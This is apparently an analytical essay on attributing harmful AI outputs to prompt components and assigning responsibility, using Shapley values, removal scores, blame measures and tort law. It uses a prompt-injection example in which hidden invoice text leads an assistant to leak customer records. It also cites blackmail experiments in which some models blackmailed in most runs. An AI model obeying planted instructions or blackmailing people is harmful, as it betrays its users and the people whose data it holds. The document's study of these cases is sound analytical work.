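*Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when the effects of two risk factors multiply, or do more than multiply, their joint effect also exceeds the sum of the separate ones. The reverse does not hold, since any joint rate between 50% and 90% here is higher than adding the effects would predict but lower than multiplying them would. Teaching slides from UCSF (2017) conclude that if both factors have an effect, they must interact on some scale. In one of their examples, the rates with neither factor, each factor alone, and both together are 2%, 5%, 7% and 10%, so the effects add exactly but do not multiply. In another, the rates are 2%, 5%, 4% and 10%, so the effects multiply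 exactly but do not add. A report that two components "do not interact" is therefore incomplete unless it names the scale.

Someone who wants to reduce the number of harmful outputs should use percentage points. Suppose the developer in the first example can remove component a from only 1,000 prompts, and must choose between prompts that contain b and prompts that don't. Removing a reduces harmful outputs from 600 to 300 in prompts with b, and from 300 to 100 in prompts without it. Choosing the prompts with b therefore prevents 100 more harmful outputs, although the effect of a in log-odds is slightly smaller there (1.25 against 1.35). VanderWeele and Knol (2014) say that one reason to study interactions is to find the groups that would benefit most when resources are limited, which is this kind of decision. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao,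 2020) quotes a guideline for epidemiologists that reports a consensus in favour of using absolute risks for public health and clinical decisions.

*The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues that risk differences vary more between groups than risk ratios or odds ratios do, so an effect stated as a ratio may carry over better to a new group, or to a new prompt with a different baseline. For that reason, an investigator can fit a model in log-odds and convert its predictions to harm rates before making any decisions. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, the guideline that Thompson and Zhao quote, points out that no scale reveals the mechanism.

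Log-odds also cause trouble when harm is rare, because a rate of zero has no finite log-odds. In the blackmail experiment on Ministral 8B, the rates were 0%, 0%, 0% and 18%, with 100 runs each. A common fix is to add half a case to each count of harmful and harmless outputs, which gives an interaction of 3.8, but adding a twentieth gives 6.1. In percentage points, the interaction is 18 and needs no correction.

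Analysts can change scale without meaning to. Lauziere and colleagues use linear regression for continuous scores and logistic regression, which works in log-odds, for yes-or-no outcomes. Under this approach, an auditor who switched from rating outputs to labelling them harmful or harmless would also change what counts as an interaction.

### Fresh samples and stored samples

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and Naudot and colleagues asked which of Shapley's axioms survive this. They compared four variants. The first draws a new output whenever the formula calls for a subset's value. The second stores the result for each subset and reuses it. A third slides a window along the prompt, calculates Shapley values for the few components inside it while keeping the rest in place, and averages over the windows. The last is the removal score. The table adds the number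 of outputs each needs for ten components, at one output per draw:

| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fresh samples | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| stored samples | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| sliding window of three | no | no | yes | 64 |
| removal score | no | yes | yes | 11 |

Shapley values normally add up to the total rise (a property called efficiency) because the intermediate values cancel. With two components, v(a) is added in a's Shapley value, as the result of adding a first, and subtracted in b's, as the starting point for adding b second, both times with a weight of one half. If v(a) is sampled separately for each term, and the first draw is harmful and the second harmless, the two terms sum to ½ × (1 − 0) = ½ instead of 0, and the shares no longer add up to the rise.

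Naudot and colleagues emphasise that averaging over more outputs does not restore exact efficiency, but it does shrink the error. If v(a) and v(b) are near 0.5 and each estimate uses 100 fresh outputs, the leftover has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 outputs per estimate, the standard deviation is about half a point.

The proof that the sliding window breaks two axioms contains a mistake. It uses four components, a, b, c and d, where a and b together have a value of 1, b and c together have a value of 1, all four have a value of 2, and every other subset has a value of zero. The proof gives them scores of ½, ½, ¼ and 0, but it leaves out the components that the method keeps in the prompt outside each window. With those included, the scores are 1, 1, ¾ and ½. The method still breaks both axioms, because the scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2, and a and c get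 different scores although they play identical roles.

Storing the results makes the values cancel again, but the axioms then apply to the stored numbers, not to the model. Suppose an assistant leaks records half the time regardless of what is in its mail, and the only component under study is a harmless newsletter. The analyst draws one output without the newsletter and one with it. In a quarter of such tests, only the output with the newsletter is a leak, so the newsletter gets a score of 1. That score satisfies all the axioms but is wrong, because the newsletter has no effect on leaks. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored results can make a model look less random than it is.

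The null player axiom doesn't protect against this, because it applies only if the measured values are equal. *MeClear* (2026), which applies Shapley values to an agent's stored memories, likewise proves efficiency only for a value function that has already been estimated and fixed. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) calculates that if every subset's value has independent noise with variance σ², each measured effect of adding a component has noise with variance 2σ², because it is the difference between two noisy values.

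For harm rates, the remedy is to sample one large batch of outputs for each subset of inputs, use the same estimated rate throughout the formula, and publish the sampling error. The shares then add up, and readers can see how much the shares might change if the experiment were repeated. The batch should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter to the decision.

### Single removals checked against other combinations

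Some researchers use single removals to define the correct attribution. One task in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues tests whether a model can name the part of a prompt that most affects its own answer. They divide a prompt into three parts, delete each in turn, and count how often the model's answer changes. The correct choice is the part whose deletion changes the answer most often.

In their worked example, two people are doing a 360-piece jigsaw puzzle at 4 and 2 pieces per minute, and the prompt asks how many hours they need. It also asks for a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 1, the correct figure, all five times:

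| Part deleted | Five answers | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| number of pieces and speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| request for a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The numbers are needed to work out the answer, but they look almost irrelevant because the model guessed a small number of hours without them, and its usual guess happened to be right. The request for a smaller number also appears to have no effect. But when the request for hours was missing, one of the five answers was 30 instead of 60, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the request for a smaller number. This is only one output, but it suggests an interaction that deleting one part of the full prompt could not reveal.

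By default, the benchmark draws one output per prompt and accepts any part that ties for first place. If a prompt contained two redundant emails and a newsletter, no single deletion would change the outcome, so all three would tie and the newsletter would count as a correct answer. If an analyst draws several outputs per prompt, the measure compares every output from the original prompt with every output from the prompt with the part deleted. A model that leaks half the time under both prompts would show a 50% rate of change for a deletion that had no effect. Subtracting one harm rate from the other would correctly give zero.

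Liu's full set of combinations shows how single removals can mislead someone who is trimming a prompt. These are the HotpotQA scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with tool use always present:

| Added to tool use | One run | Average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| structured reasoning and reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 |
| structured reasoning | 0.217 | 0.215 |
| reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| nothing | 0.284 | 0.233 |

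In the single run, starting from the first row, deleting reflection lowers the score by 0.054 and deleting structured reasoning lowers it by 0.059. Judged separately, both look worth keeping, but deleting both raises the score by 0.013, so the interaction between them is +0.126. Over ten runs, the interaction shrinks to +0.045, and the gain from deleting both is too small to distinguish from chance. Some shrinkage was likely because Liu selected the larger effects in the single run.

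Adding components one at a time can also fail, but one of Liu's examples does not show this. Liu states that on school mathematics problems the procedure would stop at tool use alone, with 22% accuracy, and miss the best combination, with 43%. But in the published results, adding reflection to tool use raises accuracy to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%.

Fitting a regression to all the combinations uses more of the data, but the fit can hide interactions. A model with one term per component explained 92% of the variation in Liu's 32 scores, and adding terms for pairs made its predictions worse. Liu infers that developers can assess each component independently. This is hard to reconcile with the same data, where some components lower the score in one prompt and raise it in another. The model probably fits well despite these reversals because tool use alone accounts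 for about 86% of the variation. The other four terms explain only about 40% of what remains.

Lauziere and colleagues had far more data. They combined eight options for an instruction with every subset of ten worked sums, five right and five wrong, which gave 8,192 prompts for each of two models. Single terms explained 72% of the variation for Mistral-7B and 76% for GPT-OSS-20B. Allowing interactions among up to four of the worked sums raised this to about 85% and 80%. Most interactions between two wrong sums were positive, so a second wrong sum usually did less damage than it would have done without the first.

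The simpler regression also estimates the score for "3+2=" with nothing added as 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS, although that score is 1 by definition. Its terms describe average effects across thousands of prompts and are a poor guide to what happens when someone adds one sentence to an empty prompt. For the ten worked sums, each term is the Banzhaf value, since every sum is present in half the prompts. The terms correlate highly with Shapley values (0.97 and 0.997), as two averages of the same effects usually would, but Lauziere and colleagues count this as validation.

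A developer who asks how many leaks per 1,000 outputs a new email filter would prevent has settled most of these choices. The component is whatever the filter blocks, removing it means showing the assistant what it would see after filtering, the scale is a count, and the outputs should come from the model at the settings it will have in use. A developer who asks what share of the leaks is due to the email must still decide how to group the other components and whether to replace a threat with silence or reassurance. More sampling would make the estimate of each possible share more precise, but it wouldn't show which share to use.

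## Whether a causal score can settle responsibility

After a leak, the people it harmed want to know who should answer for it. Causal scores measure something different. Removal scores measure the difference a component made in one particular prompt, while Shapley values and other shares are meant to measure how much each component contributed. None of these scores uses information about the people who supplied the components, who may have had very different knowledge, aims and duties.

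It also matters whether someone is looking back or ahead. Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction for software in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*. An investigator looking back asks what produced a particular outcome, while a designer looking ahead asks how much influence an event could have across many possible outcomes. Blame and compensation usually concern one past outcome.

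### Counting changes until a cause is decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a score for looking back. Start from what actually happened, and find the smallest number of other things, k, that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

If the outcome already depends on the cause, k is 0 and the degree is 1. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on it, it is not a cause and its degree is 0. (The full definition also requires that the outcome still occur after the other changes, as long as the cause itself stays in place.)

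Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could change the result. Five others would have to switch sides, making the vote 6–5, before one more switch would change the result. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six majority voters is decisive and has a degree of 1.

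The two mailboxes work in the same way. When the instruction and the email are joint causes, removing either one prevents the leak, so each has a degree of 1. When two emails are redundant causes, one of them has to go before the other becomes decisive, so each has a degree of 1/2:

| Score for each cause | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| removal score | 1 | 0 |
| degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
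| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The degree of responsibility therefore differs between the two mailboxes, while the Shapley value is the same for both. The degree is also above 0 for a redundant email and 0 for a harmless newsletter, while the removal score is 0 for both.

These degrees are not shares of a total. They add up to 2 for the joint causes, 6 for the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the unanimous one. They add up to 1 for the two redundant emails, but not for redundant causes in general. If any two of three forged documents are enough to cause a leak, each document has a degree of 1/2, for a total of 1.5.

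Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their "degree of responsibility". The only voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have a degree of 1, although the second may reasonably feel less responsible.

They give another example to show that some causes seem larger than others, but they miscalculate it. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch, which can hold 999 pounds, collapses. They give each person a degree of 1/2 and suggest weighting the loads by size. But the porch would have held either load alone, so the loads are joint causes and each has a degree of 1, with or without weighting. Weighting makes a difference only if the loads are redundant. For example, if the porch could hold just 50 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

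The result also depends on how the investigator describes the events. Suppose two people throw rocks at a bottle, either rock would break it, and one arrives first. A model that records only the throws gives each thrower a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If the model also records which rock hit the bottle, the second thrower gets 0, and the first gets 1 or 1/2, depending on which hypothetical changes the model allows. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this dependence an advantage because people then have to argue about which model best represents the case. Similarly, a log showing which of two redundant emails the assistant acted on could change the emails' degrees of responsibility.

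### What a person could have foreseen

A doctor's treatment may be decisive in a patient's death even though the doctor could not have known about the danger. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. They average the person's degree of responsibility across the situations the person considered possible before acting, weighting each situation by how likely the person thought it was.

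In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each marksman thought his rifle was as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

A court may care more about what someone should have known than what they knew. If the medical literature documents the drug's side effects, a lawyer can argue that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is then much higher, because the calculation uses the beliefs a careful doctor would have had.

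We can compute the same average using what people learn after the event, and in simple cases it then equals the attributable fraction. Suppose a farmer sprays a field with insecticide, which raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and the neighbour catches one. Of every 30 people who catch a cold after spraying, 20 would have caught it anyway, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3. If a cold costs $300, Chockler and Halpern attribute $100 of the damage to the farmer.

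With two causes, the average can differ substantially from a Shapley value. Luo and colleagues estimated the probability of each explanation for the lung cancer of one smoker who had been exposed to asbestos. If each exposure scores 1 when the cancer needed both and 1/2 when either alone would have caused it, smoking gets 87% and asbestos gets 81%. Their equal split gave smoking about 52% and asbestos about 46%.

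### Whether causes contribute by degrees

Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in amounts that such numbers could measure. Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, argues that causing something is all or nothing, but that several causes can contribute to it by different amounts. For example, if Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, neither surrounds it more than the other, because neither surrounds it alone. But if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more to surrounding it.

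His formula compares how close each joint cause comes to guaranteeing the outcome by itself:

contribution of i = P(outcome | i) / sum over all the joint causes j of P(outcome | j)

For example, four committee members vote unanimously to keep some old equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, the others have one each, and three votes are enough. If each member has an even chance of voting in favour, the motion passes with probability 0.875 given the chair's support and 0.625 given another member's support. The chair and any one other member could have passed the motion by themselves, so Kaiserman assigns the chair a contribution of 0.58 and the other member 0.42 to that way of causing the injury.

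This formula can divide joint causes unequally, but the result depends on how common each cause is as well as on the harm rates. Suppose half of all assistants have the careless instruction and one mailbox in 1,000 contains the malicious email. The probability of a leak is 0.001 given the instruction and 0.5 given the email, so the email's contribution is 99.8% and the instruction's is 0.2%. If only one assistant in 100 had the instruction, the instruction's contribution would be 9%. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by showing that its competitors were just as careless. Kaiserman allows the context to determine which facts to hold fixed, so he could reject that calculation, but someone would still have to choose the context.

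When two emails are redundant causes, Kaiserman counts two complete causings of the same outcome, and each email contributes fully to one of them. Each redundant cause therefore gets 1, while two joint causes share a total of 1. Chockler and Halpern instead give 1 to each joint cause and 1/2 to each redundant one.

Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* examines why both orderings seem reasonable. Two assassins, unaware of each other, shoot the same victim. In the first version, either bullet would have killed him. In the second, he is so hardy that it takes both. If we think of causing as producing an effect, each assassin fully caused the death in the first version but only partly caused it in the second. If we think of it as making a difference, each assassin made more of a difference in the second version, because the victim would have survived if either had not fired.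 Bernstein does not choose between these views. She points out that if responsibility follows causal contribution, it depends partly on luck, since neither assassin controlled how hardy the victim was.

Sartorio argues in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* that amounts of causal contribution are an illusion. Suppose a dish contains a lot of black beans and a little cilantro. Other beans would do just as well, but only cilantro gives the dish its taste. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro comes closer to being necessary. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributes more overall, and concludes that the question makes no sense.

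In the earlier prompt with two malicious emails and a careless instruction, each email is like the beans and the instruction is like the cilantro. An investigator can report the addition and removal scores for all three without deciding which was "more of a cause".

Conflicting measures don't prove that there are no degrees of causation, since there might be several kinds. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, reply that we can then use whatever each measure tracks, such as necessity, sufficiency or the amount of damage, without calling any of it an amount of causation. They describe a bankruptcy in which a mildly negligent director lost the company $1 million and a grossly negligent one lost it $100,000. Someone who wants to hold the second director more responsible can appeal to the degree of negligence, but it would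 be strange to call that director a larger cause, since the first lost ten times as much money.

This reply seems right for prompts. A removal score of 0.5 means the same thing whether or not causation comes in degrees. The philosophical dispute matters mainly when someone claims that one of these scores is the true measure of responsibility.

### How courts handle harm that nobody can divide

Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful harm, can avoid dividing a harm among its causes. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full loss from any of the parties legally responsible for it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a $100 bottle that two rocks hit at once. If one thrower has no money, the owner can collect the whole $100 from the other.

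Under joint and several liability, several parties can each owe the whole loss, but the victim can recover it only once. This lets causal responsibility overlap without overpaying the victim, whereas payments by attributable fraction could add up to more than the loss.

The rule also applies to redundant causes. A wrongdoer generally can't escape responsibility by showing that another wrongdoer's act would have been enough to cause the harm. Otherwise, two people whose acts were each enough could both escape responsibility.

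The parties may still dispute how to divide the damages among themselves. In many places, a defendant who has paid can claim a contribution from the others, and courts consider fault as well as cause when they decide how much. English courts, for example, consider how blameworthy each party was and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. Courts take a similar approach when victims are partly at fault. Kaiserman describes a British law of 1945 that lets a court reduce the victim's compensation by whatever amount it considers "just and equitable", given the victim's share in the responsibility.

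Some places have moved away from making one defendant pay the other defendants' shares of the damages. Australia introduced proportionate liability for some claims in the early 2000s, limiting each defendant's payment to the share the court considers just. Most American states have adopted it for some kinds of harm.

Kaiserman argues that each defendant should be liable for a share of the loss equal to its causal contribution. Suppose two companies each negligently start a small fire, and the fires, harmless separately, join and burn down a woman's house. If one company's contribution is 0.4, it owes her 40% of the loss. If the other company is bankrupt, she has to absorb the remaining 60%, whereas joint and several liability would let her collect everything from the solvent company. If each fire would have destroyed the house alone, Kaiserman makes each company liable for the full loss.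 But he gives a company that pays no claim against the other, so the woman's choice of whom to sue determines who bears the cost.

The choice between these rules depends partly on who should bear the risk that a wrongdoer cannot pay. Measuring a model's harm rates more precisely would not help decide who should bear that risk.

### One prompt and four parties

In the examples so far, "the developer" has written the assistant's instructions. In practice, one company often trains the model, and another company, the operator, builds a product on it and writes the standing instructions. A user then makes a request, and the prompt may include documents from third parties.

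Suppose an operator tells its assistant to follow any steps described in attached files. A user asks the assistant to process an invoice. The invoice contains hidden text requesting customer records, and the assistant sends them. Suppose too that the leak happens every time with all three components and never without one of them. Each component then has a removal score of 1, a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The four parties' positions are much less alike:

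| Party | What it supplied | What it knew or should have known | What it was trying to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| third party | the invoice | what the hidden text was for | steal the records |
| operator | the instruction | that files can contain planted requests | save staff time |
| user | the request | nothing about the hidden text | pay a bill |
| model developer | the model | that its model sometimes obeys planted requests | sell a useful product |

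Most people would mainly blame the third party. They might excuse the user but also hold the operator responsible for failing to protect its customers' data. The equal scores don't justify any of these judgments.

The prompt could be word for word the same if the user, rather than the supplier, had planted the hidden text in the invoice before asking the assistant to process it. The user would then be the main culprit, and the supplier would be innocent. Every harm rate would be the same as before, so any formula that uses only harm rates has to give the same scores in both cases.

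Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can separate some of the parties because it accounts for what they could foresee. In the original story, an operator who should have expected a 5% chance of a successful attack has a degree of blame of 0.05, and a user who reasonably thought the chance was one in 1,000 has a degree of 0.001. But if the thief sent the same invoice to thousands of companies, expecting it to work on one in 1,000, the thief's degree of blame for this leak is 0.001, the same as the user's. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have taken, and that moral judgments need both.

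The law sometimes treats a deliberate act, rather than an earlier careless one, as the cause of a harm. In a case from the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, someone throws a lit cigarette near a forest. The fire is about to go out when another person deliberately pours oil on it, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré regard only the second person as the cause. An operator might similarly argue that the thief caused the harm by hiding the text, and that the operator's own carelessness did not. The argument is weaker if the operator had a duty to guard against just this kind of attack.

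The model developer has no score, because every run used the same model. An investigator could test the model's role by running the same prompt on a different model. With Anthropic's blackmail prompt, for example, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and Llama 4 Maverick in none. But the result depends on which model is substituted. A model that cannot process invoices would not leak the records either, and it would be unreasonable to blame the developer for not supplying that model. A fairer comparison would use a model that does the same job with the safeguards the developer ought to have included. To choose that model, the investigator must first decide what the developer owed its customers.

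### Responsibility when people and AI systems work together

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, build such standards into their method. They object that using Shapley values tends to assign blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's sense of responsibility. They also object to measuring blame by actual probabilities alone, without considering what an AI system should be expected to know.

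The objection about contribution depends on what the value function measures. A diligent participant gets a large share if the function measures work done, but if it measures harm, a participant whose work prevents harm gets a negative share, no matter how much work it does. The objection about standards is stronger, because harm rates describe what the system did, not what it should have done.

To judge a policy, Qi and colleagues compare it with an alternative:

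blameworthiness = max(0, P(harm | policy) − P(harm | alternative))

This score is a removal score with a chosen replacement, except that it can't be negative. It is then reduced if the policy saves money or effort.

For individual errors, they consider a system in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. An error is avoidable if the person would have got the case right, and inevitable otherwise. They assign responsibility as follows:

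| Error | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| avoidable | the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| inevitable, not flagged | the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| inevitable, flagged | the person who decided |

Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, with a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one standing in for the doctor. The system made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, and it had flagged two of the inevitable ones. The AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although flagging would have prevented only 73. Qi and colleagues defend this by arguing that a responsible AI system should always consider asking for help, even if asking would not have changed the outcome.

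That is a sensible way to judge how the system behaved, since nobody could know in advance which errors a doctor would repeat. It is less convincing as a basis for compensation, because in 83 cases the patient would have received the same wrong diagnosis anyway. The experiment also can't show how real doctors would have performed. Although the AI is a responsible party under the rules, it cannot pay compensation, so a company or a person would have to.

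The same approach could apply to the invoice. If the assistant sent the records without asking the user to confirm, Qi and colleagues would hold the designer of the confirmation step responsible, even if a hurried user would have clicked "yes" and the missing confirmation therefore had a removal score of zero.

### Screening out parties and dividing costs

An investigator can still use causal scores to rule some parties out. If a newsletter makes no difference in any combination with the other components, its sender did not help cause the leak and should not have to pay for it. The investigator needs to check every combination because each of two redundant emails also has a removal score of zero. The sender of a malicious email that had no effect may still deserve punishment for the attempt, but that is separate from paying for the leak.

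A failure to act needs a different test, because it leaves nothing in the prompt to remove. If the operator should have installed a filter, the investigator can add one and run the prompt again. If the assistant leaks the records just as often with the filter, the missing filter did not cause the leak, however careless the operator was.

The scores can also help to divide a cost once people have decided whose conduct counts. Suppose the leak in the original story cost $900,000. The Shapley values assign $300,000 each to the third party, the operator and the user. If a court excuses the user, it could leave the user's $300,000 with the victims or divide it between the other two. Alternatively, it could treat the user's ordinary request as part of the background and recalculate. The invoice and the instruction would then each have a Shapley value of one half, or $450,000.

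When two parties are about equally at fault, a causal share may be a reasonable way to divide compensation between them. When they are not, a court can still use it as evidence of causation, alongside evidence of fault. An operator and a model developer could also agree in advance to divide any compensation by Shapley values. Their agreement would be a reason to use the rule even if it does not measure anything deeper. The contract would need to specify the components, the replacement for each one, the scale and the number of samples, since either company could otherwise choose the version that made its own share smaller.
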